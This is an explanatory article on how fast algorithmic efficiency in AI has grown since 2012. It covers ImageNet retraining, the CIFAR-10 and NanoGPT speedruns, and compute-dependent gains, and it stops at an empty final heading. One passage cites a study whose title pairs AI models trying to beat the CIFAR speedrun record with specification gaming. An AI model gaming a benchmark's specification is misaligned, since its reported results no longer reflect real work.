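# Growth rates of algorithmic efficiency in AI across periods since 2012

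## How efficiency growth is measured and expressed as a yearly rate

Algorithmic efficiency in AI measures how little computation a method needs to train a model to a given level of performance. It rises when researchers find better network designs, training procedures or, on wider definitions, data. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, name algorithms, data and computing power as the three factors behind AI progress, and note that algorithms have been harder to quantify than the other two. Most measurements begin in 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, started the current wave of interest in the field.

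Estimates of how fast efficiency grows differ widely, and the higher ones mostly come from recent years. Hernandez and Brown's figures for image classifiers between 2012 and 2019 amount to about 1.7× a year. Anson Ho, who compiled the estimates for language models in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) for the research organisation Epoch AI, lists central values from 3× to 20×. The higher figures for later periods may reflect faster progress, different methods of measurement, or both. Hernandez and Brown trained old and new networks themselves and counted the operations. Researchers who study recent language models mostly work from published results, often without knowing how much computing a developer used, and the benchmarks become too easy too quickly to be used for a decade.

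A real change in the rate would matter because *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes large, sustained efficiency gains as one sign that AI is speeding up AI research. More direct evidence is mostly not public. The AI company Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that the rate of efficiency growth, mainly in running models rather than training them, contributes more than any other input to the uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate itself on fixed hardware.

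### Compute, gains and halving times

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) times the number of text units in the training data. This count excludes the dollar cost of the operations, which can fall much faster. Hernandez and Brown found that the operations needed to match ResNet-50, an image network more accurate than AlexNet, had fallen tenfold, while entrants in a public contest cut the dollar cost of doing so 184-fold. Cheaper hardware, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the chips also lower the dollar cost.

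Suppose that a laboratory needs 8 × 10^20 FLOP to train a model to a certain test score in January 2020, but only 2 × 10^20 in January 2022 because methods have improved. Efficiency has risen fourfold. The compute needed has halved twice in 24 months, so the halving time is 12 months. If the laboratory now uses 8 × 10^20 FLOP with the new methods, and the fourfold saving holds at this larger scale, the resulting model matches one that would have taken 32 × 10^20 FLOP with the 2020 methods. This figure is the model's effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date.

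The fourfold figure is also the compute-equivalent gain of the new methods. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced this measure to compare techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as teaching it to use a calculator. To calculate the gain, researchers add the technique to a model trained with compute C and measure its performance. They then estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to perform as well without the technique. The gain is C′/C, and it applies only to the benchmark and model family used. A technique with a gain of 5 on arithmetic may be less useful overall than five times the training compute, which tends to improve a model on all kinds of tasks.

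In the example, one number described both the compute saved at the old score and the extra performance at the old budget. That works only if the new methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, so that on a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute, their curve lies a constant distance to the left of the curve for the old methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states that efficiency and training compute are interchangeable only where algorithmic progress does not depend on scale. If that distance varies, the gain depends on scale, and a measurement at a small, old target can differ greatly from one made at the frontier.

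Measuring against a fixed target also captures only catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to repeat something a model has already done. Chan and colleagues point out that the compute needed to score 50% on a benchmark could fall every year while the best attainable score stays at 75%.

### From halving time to yearly rate

Some researchers report a halving time, others a factor per year, and others a total gain over several years. All of these convert to a log growth rate, g, the natural logarithm of the yearly efficiency factor. If the halving time is T months, compute halves 12/T times in a year, so efficiency multiplies by 2 raised to the power 12/T. Taking the natural logarithm gives

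g = 12 ln 2 / T,

and the yearly factor is exp(g). Since 12 ln 2 is about 8.32, Hernandez and Brown's 16 months give g = 8.32/16 = 0.52, or 1.7× a year. The nine months that Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated for image classification give 0.92, or 2.5×. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, arrived at 8.4 months, which is 0.99, or 2.7×; later writers usually round this to 3×. In reverse, an estimate of 6× a year has g = ln 6 = 1.79 and a halving time of 8.32/1.79, or 4.6 months.

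Dividing ln R by the number of years converts a total gain of R into a yearly log growth rate. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) instead converts total gains into doublings per year, which give the same rate when multiplied by ln 2. Hernandez and Brown's total gain of 44× over seven years gives a rate of 0.54 per year, close to the 0.52 calculated from their rounded halving time.

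| Halving time (months) | Log growth rate per year | Yearly factor | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.35 | 1.4× | 29% |
| 16 | 0.52 | 1.7× | 41% |
| 9 | 0.92 | 2.5× | 60% |
| 8.4 | 0.99 | 2.7× | 63% |
| 4.6 | 1.79 | 6× | 83% |
| 3 | 2.77 | 16× | 94% |

For comparison, the top row shows the two-year doubling of Moore's law, the long-run trend in computer hardware. The last column gives the figure in the form that Chan and colleagues propose companies report. Fast rates look similar in this form, with 6× and 16× a year only 11 percentage points apart.

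Yearly factors mislead in the other direction. An increase from 3× to 6× a year is a 63% rise in speed, not a doubling, because the log growth rate goes from 1.10 to 1.79. A year's gain at 6× would take about 20 months at 3×. Progress twice as fast as 3× a year is 9× a year, because two years' worth of gains, 3 × 3, arrive in one. Speeds should therefore be compared on the log scale. Economic models of AI research also use this scale. For example, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) measures acceleration by the proportional growth rate of software quality, (1/A) dA/dt, which is g in continuous form.

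Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth of 1.5× from better hardware, 2.5× from larger investment and 3× from algorithms to get 11.25× growth in effective compute. In natural logarithms, this becomes a sum: 0.41 + 0.92 + 1.10 ≈ 2.42, of which algorithms supply a little under half. Ho and colleagues similarly estimate separate rates for the efficient use of parameters and of data, then add them to get the rate for compute. Halving times do not add this way. If better use of parameters alone would halve the compute needed every 12 months, and better use of data alone every 24, the two together would halve it every 8.

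### Intervals and windows

Each rate is estimated from a limited sample of models, and a confidence interval expresses the resulting uncertainty. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples, provided that the statistical assumptions hold. Converting an interval of halving times to yearly rates reverses the order of its ends, because a longer halving time means a slower rate. Ho and colleagues estimate a halving time of 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which converts to a log growth rate of 0.58 to 1.85, or 1.8× to 6.3× a year. Erdil and Besiroglu's interval of 4 to 25 months converts to 1.4× to 8× a year. On the log scale, the upper end of each range is several times the lower end.

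These intervals depend heavily on the model's assumptions. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten best-performing versions of their statistical model instead of relying on one, the median hardly moved, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, or growth of 256× to 1.6× a year. An interval from a single model therefore understates the uncertainty. Published ranges also cannot be compared without adjustment, because some cover 80% or 90% instead of 95%, and some are credible intervals, which express degrees of belief after weighing the evidence.

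The period 2012–2019 lies inside 2012–2023, so a rate for the longer period already includes the earlier years. If the longer period has the higher rate, the difference between the two rates understates the change, because the slower early years pull the longer average down. When both rates are simple averages of the same measure, the rate for the later years can be found by subtraction. This does not work for the rates of 0.52 for 2012–2019 and 0.99 for 2012–2023, because the first comes from retrained image classifiers and the second from a curve fitted to published language models. Eleven years at 0.99 make 10.9 log units and seven years at 0.52 make 3.6, so subtraction would leave 7.3 units for the last four years, or 1.8 a year (about 6×). That would suggest a sharp acceleration after 2019, but the figure does not describe progress in either field.

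Successive windows, such as 2012–2017 followed by 2017–2023, share no years and allow a direct comparison, especially when one method covers both. Ho and colleagues compared periods within their own data by letting the growth rate change once, and they tried the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 as the breakpoint. Because they used the same method on both sides, a difference between the two cannot come from a change of method. But each side has fewer models, which makes the estimates less precise, and they describe their test as statistically under-powered. Their data are also thin before 2017, so even the rate for the full window is weighted towards its later years.

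### Algorithms and software progress

Efficiency figures also differ in what they count as an improvement. In the narrow sense, algorithmic progress covers network design and training procedure. Hernandez and Brown come close to measuring just this, because all their networks were trained on the same set of labelled photographs, ImageNet, and had to reach the same accuracy on it. Developers of language models also change the training data. They filter text from the web, adjust the mix of sources and add text generated by other models, and a model trained on better data needs less compute to reach a given score.

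Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page groups algorithms, data quality and training techniques together, and notes that people often call the combined gains "algorithmic progress". Ho considers that name something of a misnomer and prefers "software progress", because he thinks better data may account for most of the gain. Usage is not settled, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists data as a driver of progress separate from algorithms. Ho and colleagues kept "algorithmic" in their title, but they acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish algorithms that make better use of data from better data.

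Estimates from different periods can differ even when the pace of progress has not changed, if the earlier study holds data fixed and the later one also counts gains from better data. Suppose that algorithms in the narrow sense improved at a steady 0.52 a year in natural-log terms, and that better data contributed a further 0.50 a year throughout. An early study with fixed data would find growth of 1.7× a year, and a later study of software progress would find 2.8×.

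Data can also lower the measured compute by moving it elsewhere. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT for 3% of its training budget. Researchers usually count only the small model's own training, so the saving looks like an efficiency gain even though the larger model also took compute to train. Distillation also fits poorly with the idea of effective compute, because it lets developers copy an existing capability with little compute but doesn't let the largest training budget reach a new one.

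Ho and colleagues cover only pretraining, the first training on large data sets, and leave out post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour and reasoning. Several later estimates include some post-training gains, although developers publish too little about the compute involved for anyone to measure those gains properly. Other researchers measure the cost of running a finished model rather than the cost of training it. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* cautions against comparing a running-cost figure directly with a training-efficiency figure for a fixed vision target, even after converting both to doublings per year.

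## Retraining image classifiers and small language models to a fixed target

The most direct way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to train models with methods from different years until each reaches the same score, and count the operations each one takes. Because the target is fixed, no statistical model is needed to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger budgets. However, the cost of training all the models restricts the design to small, old targets.

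### ImageNet from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy as their target, which required a network to include the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs in ImageNet. They compared AlexNet with 15 later networks, mostly using public code with its recommended settings, and counted the compute used to train each network until it reached the target. They calculated this compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the data set (epochs). EfficientNet's developers supplied the training figures for that network, the last in the series.

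Five networks lowered the record in turn. The dates come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list for tracking such results.

| Date | Network | Epochs | Compute (10^15 FLOP) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | AlexNet | 90 | 266 | 1× |
| September 2014 | GoogLeNet | 8 | 61 | 4.3× |
| April 2017 | MobileNet | 11 | 24 | 11× |
| July 2017 | ShuffleNet | 24 | 13 | 21× |
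| June 2018 | ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 11 | 25× |
| May 2019 | EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 6 | 44× |

The networks saved compute in different ways. GoogLeNet needed one-eleventh as many epochs as AlexNet, although each epoch took 2.6 times as many operations. ShuffleNet's savings came more from the operations per epoch, which fell by a factor of 5.5. Many newer networks set no efficiency record. VGG-11 ends up more accurate than AlexNet but needed 38% more compute to match AlexNet's accuracy, and ResNet-50 needed almost twice as much compute as the older GoogLeNet.

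The measured gain also depends on details of the training procedure. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. Hernandez and Brown calculate that stopping there would have reduced the gain from 44× to 30×, or from 1.7× to 1.6× a year. For the later networks, they smoothed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the network changes at each step. This often raised measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, equal to one to three years of progress at the rate they found.

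### How the rate depends on the dates

Because there are only six record holders, the yearly rate depends heavily on the start and end dates chosen. The rates below follow from the dates and gains in the first table.

| Window | Gain | Log growth rate per year | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 – May 2019 | 44× | 0.54 | 1.7× |
| June 2012 – September 2014 | 4.3× | 0.64 | 1.9× |
| September 2014 – April 2017 | 2.6× | 0.36 | 1.4× |
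| June 2012 – April 2017 | 11× | 0.49 | 1.6× |
| April 2017 – May 2019 | 4.0× | 0.66 | 1.9× |
| June 2012 – July 2017 | 21× | 0.60 | 1.8× |
| July 2017 – May 2019 | 2.1× | 0.39 | 1.5× |

The series is good evidence for an average of about 1.7× a year over seven years, but it cannot show whether the rate changed during that time. Splitting it at MobileNet, in April 2017, makes progress speed up from 1.6× to 1.9× a year, while splitting it at ShuffleNet, 11 weeks later, makes progress slow from 1.8× to 1.5×. A study that ended in March 2017, just before MobileNet, would have found 1.4× a year since AlexNet.

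### Higher accuracy, translation and games

Hernandez and Brown report that the compute needed to reach the higher accuracy of ResNet-50 (92.9%) fell tenfold between that network and EfficientNet, and they give a halving time of 17 months. They were surprised at how close this was to the 16 months for AlexNet's accuracy. However, ResNet-50 appeared in December 2015 and EfficientNet in May 2019, and a tenfold gain between those dates gives a halving time of about 12.5 months, or 1.9× a year, which weakens the agreement. OpenAI's list also gives compute figures for the two networks that differ by a factor of 23 rather than 10, which would raise the rate to 2.5× a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* criticises the method for its sensitivity to the choice of benchmark and threshold, and the ResNet-50 result supports that criticism.

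Efficiency improved faster in translation. In 2017 the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed 61× less compute to match the English-to-French score of Seq2Seq, a 2014 system. At that rate, the compute needed halves every six months, a gain of 4× a year. A second comparison, with Google's 2016 system GNMT, gave a 9× gain in about a year. Hernandez and Brown calculated these gains from published compute totals rather than by retraining the models. The Transformer's developers told them how far into training it had matched each older system. It matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through, so the gain is 4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18), or 61. Both comparisons end with the Transformer, so they measure the effect of one unusually good design more than a steady trend.

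The results for games cover even shorter periods. AlphaZero matched the Go program AlphaGo Zero with 8× less compute about a year later. OpenAI retrained its Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, to the same skill level with 5× less compute after two months, but part of the original compute went to adapting to changes in the game. A single group did the work in each case, and Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing these rates with those for image recognition and translation.

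### Image classification after 2019

OpenAI invited other researchers to add to its list, but the list has no entry later than May 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu's statistical estimate for ImageNet dates from 2022, and no one appears to have published a yearly rate for image classifiers covering the years since. The closest substitute is a series of speed records for training a classifier to a target accuracy, usually 94%, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

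When the Stanford contest DAWNBench closed in April 2018, the best time for training a model to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a single graphics chip (GPU) was 341 seconds, according to Cambridge Network. The *hlb-CIFAR10* project later cut the time on one NVIDIA A100 GPU from about 18.1 seconds to under 6.3. In April 2024, *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) cut it to 3.29 seconds. Training thus became 104× faster after 2018, or 2.2× a year, but this includes gains from faster chips. If newer hardware contributed a factor of 2.5, better methods and code account for 1.9× a year.

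Progress at this target then slowed. Jordan reached 2.59 seconds and the company Hiverge 1.98, both on an A100. Hiverge's time was still the record when *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) had AI models try to beat it. The drop from 3.29 to 1.98 seconds took about two years, which is a speedup of 1.2× to 1.3× a year. The slowdown may be weak evidence about image classification in general, because few people work on this record and there is little left to cut from a two-second run.

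Here too, the measured gain depends on the target accuracy. Jordan's *CIFAR-10 Airbench* lists a time of 27.3 seconds for 96% accuracy, down from 46.3 seconds in the April 2024 paper. That is a 1.7× improvement, compared with 1.27× for 94% accuracy. On a log scale, the gain at the harder target is more than twice as large.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Language models have a similar contest with many more entries, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors train a small language model on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs as fast as they can. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024) sets the target as a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and 3.28 means that the model gives the correct token a geometric average probability of about 4%. Contributors may change the network, the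 training procedure and the code, but not the stream of text, so the data stay fixed, as they did for Hernandez and Brown.

The series starts with a 45-minute run by the researcher Andrej Karpathy in May 2024. By October 2025 the record was 2.35 minutes, and in May 2026 *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported a time of 81.2 seconds. The table divides the series at several dates. For February 2025, when the organisers changed the timing rules, it uses their re-timed figure.

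| Window | Training time (minutes) | Log growth rate per year | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 – January 2025 | 45 → 2.93 | 4.10 | 60× |
| February – July 2025 | 3.00 → 2.86 | 0.10 | 1.1× |
| July – October 2025 | 2.86 → 2.35 | 0.71 | 2.0× |
| October 2025 – May 2026 | 2.35 → 1.35 | 0.93 | 2.5× |
| February 2025 – May 2026 | 3.00 → 1.35 | 0.60 | 1.8× |
| May 2024 – May 2026 | 45 → 1.35 | 1.75 | 5.8× |

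Karpathy's run was essentially a replication of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, on newer hardware and with better data, so contributors could add five years of published ideas in a few months. The 60-fold annual rate of the first eight months therefore doesn't show that language models in general were improving that fast. In an April note, METR (2026) sorted the 77 records up to March 2026 by the origin of their main idea. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries accounted for a factor of 6.7 in the total 31× speed-up, adapted ideas for a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun for a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records used an invented idea, the Muon optimizer, a rule for updating the network's parameters. Over the 22 months, the 1.6× gain from invented ideas amounts to about 1.3× a year.

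Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives 1.6× a year. This is close to the 1.58× that he and his colleagues had found for 2012–2023 in retraining experiments at a similar scale, and slightly below Hernandez and Brown's 1.7× for ImageNet. Calculated this way, the fixed-target evidence does not suggest that small-scale methods improved faster after 2019 than before. The comparison is loose, because one task is language and the other is vision, and a seven-year average can hide a recent acceleration.

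The windows since February 2025 avoid most of the catching up, and within them the pace increased from 1.1× to 2.5× a year. But METR (2026) found that the average gain per record had stayed steady since January 2025. Records came more often instead, with 20 between February and October 2025 and 41 in the following six months. From interviews and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record, METR concluded that a 1% improvement took roughly 16 hours of human labour, with no clear trend. METR considers these estimates very uncertain. If they are roughly right, the speedrun accelerated because contributors put in more work rather than because ideas became easier to find.

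AI agents contributed little to this. By April 2026 they had shared credit for four records. When METR gave recent models a budget of up to $10,000 each to improve the March record on their own, the best of them found speed-ups of 1% to 1.5%.

### Fewer operations or faster code

Hernandez and Brown counted operations, while the speed contests measure time, which a contestant can also reduce by writing code that keeps the chips busier or by storing numbers with fewer digits. The number of training tokens gives a first indication of how much of the speedup came from fewer operations and how much from faster execution. Karpathy's run used 10 billion tokens. BlinkDL's *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* preserves a November 2024 copy of the project's page, which lists 1.7 billion tokens and 7.8 minutes. Tokens had fallen 5.9-fold and time 5.8-fold, so the time per token had not improved.

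Yet several of the records up to then came from faster code. Sharing Muon's extra calculations among the GPUs cut the time from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes, a new version of the PyTorch software library cut it to 12.0, and a shorter number format later cut it from 8.2 to 7.8. Together, these three changes made training 1.33 times as fast. Other changes, such as Muon itself, had added work to each training step, and the faster code only offset that work.

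By October 2025, the record run used 0.73 billion tokens, a 14-fold drop since the start of the contest. Training time had fallen 19-fold, so time per token had fallen by a factor of 1.4. Part of that gain came from doing fewer operations per token, because contributors had removed layers from the network and shortened the stretches of text it looked back over. Gundlach used AI models to estimate the operations behind each record and attributes a speedup of only about 1.1× over the whole contest to faster code and number formats. The speedrun's times are therefore a fair guide to algorithmic efficiency.

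Faster code played a somewhat larger role on CIFAR-10. Standard training of a ResNet-18 network to 96% accuracy takes seven minutes and 32.3 × 10^15 FLOP, while Jordan's method takes 27.3 seconds and 3.1 × 10^15 FLOP. Operations fell 10-fold and training time fell 15-fold, so running the operations faster contributed a factor of about 1.5.

Earlier gains from code are harder to measure. Gundlach compares the roughly $50,000 cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019 with the $672 that Karpathy spent reproducing it in 2024. He allows a factor of 10 for cheaper hardware and a factor of 3 for better data and fewer repeated passes through it. That leaves about 2.25× for faster code and fuller use of the chips, but the inputs are so uncertain that the figure could be anywhere from negligible to fairly large.

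Karpathy has since cut the cost further in nanochat, a project that allows better training data as well as better methods. In a January 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, he puts the cost at $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years, or 2.5× a year. Removing Gundlach's hardware factor of about 11 leaves 1.8× a year. This measure is broader than the speedrun because it includes data and fuller use of the chips, but both rates are well below the 3× or more a year that most later estimates for language models give.

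### Small targets and the frontier

The speedrun's main contest uses a model of about 124 million parameters. Karpathy's original run took roughly 7 × 10^18 FLOP, and the largest training runs now use more than ten million times as much. Some of the project's results suggest that its gains shrink as models grow. When Jordan applied the methods of January 2025 to a model of 350 million parameters, training time fell 12-fold, from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, compared with 15-fold for the small model. An October 2024 version matched the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, at 2.5 times lower cost than Karpathy's method, when the small model's training time had fallen nearly fourfold. These comparisons mix time and money, and Gundlach regards the gains at the three sizes as broadly similar, but Jordan and colleagues expect some of the techniques not to work at larger scales.

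Other gains grow with scale, and a small target misses most of their value. A fixed target also captures only progress in matching an existing result. Hernandez and Brown therefore could not measure how much compute AlexNet saved over earlier methods, because nobody had trained those methods to AlexNet's accuracy. They argue that such first achievements might represent a 100-fold gain or more. For this reason, and because efficiency had improved faster in translation and games, they thought the ImageNet figure probably underestimated the gains for the largest systems of the time. They still used it to calculate effective compute, multiplying a 25-fold gain in efficiency by a 300,000-fold increase in training compute between 2012 and 2018 to get 7.5 million, but described this part of their work as more speculative.

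Some speedrun inventions are also used in large models. The optimizer Muon, for example, was used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese language models. In the speedrun, Muon needs about two-thirds as many tokens as the older optimizer Adam to reach the same performance, but measuring its benefit for a model like Kimi K2 would require training that model again without it.

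## Experiments showing that efficiency gains depend on the amount of compute

Researchers can train old and new methods at several smaller sizes, rather than retraining the largest models, and check whether the compute saving grows, shrinks or stays the same as size increases. If it grows, the rate of efficiency gains in a period depends on both how quickly developers raised their training compute and how many new methods they found.

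### Comparisons at two model sizes

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divided improvements into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, changing one component at a time. They calculated compute-equivalent gains from the number of steps each model took to reach a given loss.

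| Change | Classified as | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

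Layer normalization keeps signals inside the network at a steady size, rotary encoding marks the order of tokens, and FlashAttention is faster code for the same calculation. The last two changes reduce the memory or work a Transformer needs to relate tokens to one another.

Sanderson and colleagues think these results support their classification, but the support is weak. The two compute-dependent changes did less harm in the larger model, but neither saved any compute. The combined gain of the three compute-independent changes fell by more than half on a log scale, so it also depended on compute.

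For the Transformer, the team relied on published figures. It matched the best earlier English-to-French system with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10^19, a 23-fold reduction, and a larger version matched a group of combined models with about 50 times less compute. The team put the gain at 20–50×. In the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, team member Josephson (2025) attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain in language models to compute-dependent advances and argues that these took large amounts of compute to develop.

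A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* disputed the second claim. The three largest advances on the team's list all came from experiments of around 10^19 FLOP or less, about seven orders of magnitude below the largest training runs of 2025. Researchers can therefore still find a method whose benefit grows with scale by running small experiments, if they measure how the benefit changes with scale. The commenter also objected that multi-query attention is meant to make finished models cheaper to run, which a training experiment cannot measure.

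### Removing one component at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to try to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 that they derive from Ho and colleagues' statistical estimate. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent, adjusted the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

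Most of the components had small effects. Normalizing signals before each layer's calculation instead of after it saved the most compute, a factor of 1.87. The optimizer AdamW was 1.67 times as efficient as plain stochastic gradient descent, and rotary encoding was 1.44 times as efficient as the original Transformer's way of marking word order. SwiGLU, a newer activation function, improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made less than a 5% difference.

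The gains from different changes also overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates for all the changes since the LSTM, the main type of language network before the Transformer, predicts a gain of 21.7×, but Gundlach and colleagues found only 7.9× when they compared the complete modern Transformer with an LSTM. Four of the changes made since 2017 should together have given 3.55× but gave 1.33×. Their explanation is that the parts of a network suit one another, so an old part does more harm in a modern design than it did in the designs of its own time. The size of the overlap is uncertain because the combined figures come from curves fitted across several model sizes. Individual training runs give 5.9× for the first comparison and 2.7× for the second.

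Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens or mixture-of-experts designs. Published estimates for these improvements raise the small-scale total to about 76×, which is about 1/290 of 22,000×. The researchers therefore looked for improvements whose value rises with compute.

### LSTMs, Transformers and the function f(C)

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time, while a Transformer processes all the tokens in a passage at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters on the same web text. They then fitted a curve to the lowest loss each design achieved at each level of compute.

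The comparison of two methods across scales uses a function, f(C), instead of a single compute-equivalent gain. If the old method reaches some loss with compute C, the new method reaches the same loss with C/f(C). For a scale-independent improvement, f(C) is constant.

The function follows from the two fitted curves. Each describes the loss above 1.9, which is the part that no model can remove because text is not fully predictable. For the LSTM this excess is 39.7 × C^−0.067, and for the modern Transformer it is 86.2 × C^−0.093. Let C′ be the compute with which the Transformer matches an LSTM trained with C. Then

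86.2 × C′^−0.093 = 39.7 × C^−0.067.

Solving for C′ gives about 4,200 × C^0.72, and dividing C by this gives

f(C) = C/C′ ≈ 0.00024 × C^0.28.

Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute thus multiplies the Transformer's advantage by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. If the two curves had equal exponents, C would cancel out and f would be constant.

These rounded constants give only approximate gains. In the paper's own figures, the Transformer is 7.9 times as efficient at an excess loss of 3.4 and 29 times as efficient at 2.5, which takes more compute to reach. Extending the curves to 2017 training budgets gives a gain of about 77×, above the 20–50× that Sanderson and colleagues calculated from translation results.

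The other changes left the slope almost unchanged. A "retro" Transformer with the four older components has an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, and switching optimizers also made little difference. Earlier studies disagreed on whether a network's design can alter the slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite one study of speech models that found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs, and two others that made different comparisons and found little change in the exponents.

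### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla change and the total gain

The second scale-dependent improvement was a better balance between parameters and training tokens, with no change to the network's architecture. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any additional compute on more parameters, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens only as C^0.27, where C is training compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed with a model named Chinchilla that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. The earlier advice had come from experiments on small models, where the error reduced efficiency only slightly.

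Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much compute a developer would waste by following the 2020 advice if the 2022 results are correct. Their formula gives almost no waste at 10^19 FLOP, a factor of 1.2 at 10^20, 3.4 at 10^22 and 7 at 10^23. It overstates the historical gain if developers did not follow the 2020 advice, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

At a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the pieces combine as follows.

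| Change | Gain | Natural logarithm | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, scaled by the 2020 advice | 352× | 5.9 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7× | 1.3 | 16% |
| All scale-independent changes | 2.6× | 1.0 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 8.1 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain on a log scale. The total gain averages 2.1× a year over 2012–2023. It is smaller than 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. Better data, untested innovations or errors in the exponents could explain the gap.

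The total efficiency gain is much less certain than the share attributed to the two changes. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930×. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory that led the work, attributed 91% of the gains to the same two changes at a 2025 budget of 2 × 10^23 FLOP in its summary of the first version.

Progress was much slower for developers with small compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the period, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to a decade of Moore's law.

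### The choice of reference method

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern Transformers that use the same algorithms, including a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many sub-networks. Only the training compute increases from model to model, at the historical rate of 4.1× a year.

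The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because each model is larger than the last and Transformers' efficiency advantage over LSTMs increases with size. It grows by 0% when measured against dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, because the mixture-of-experts design is assumed to save a factor of 2 at every scale. Both rates are correct. The first describes how much more compute someone still using LSTMs would need each year to keep up, and the second is zero because nobody has improved the method.

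The estimate of zero growth against dense Transformers assumes that mixture-of-experts designs save compute by the same factor at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that contradict this, because both found that the saving grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold saving at 10^20. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a reason why many comparisons find smaller savings. Mixture-of-experts and dense models need very different numbers of tokens per active parameter, so an experiment that doesn't use the best number for each underestimates the difference. If the larger estimates are right, the series would also show growth against dense Transformers, and the scale-dependent share of past gains would exceed 88%.

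### Consequences for comparing periods

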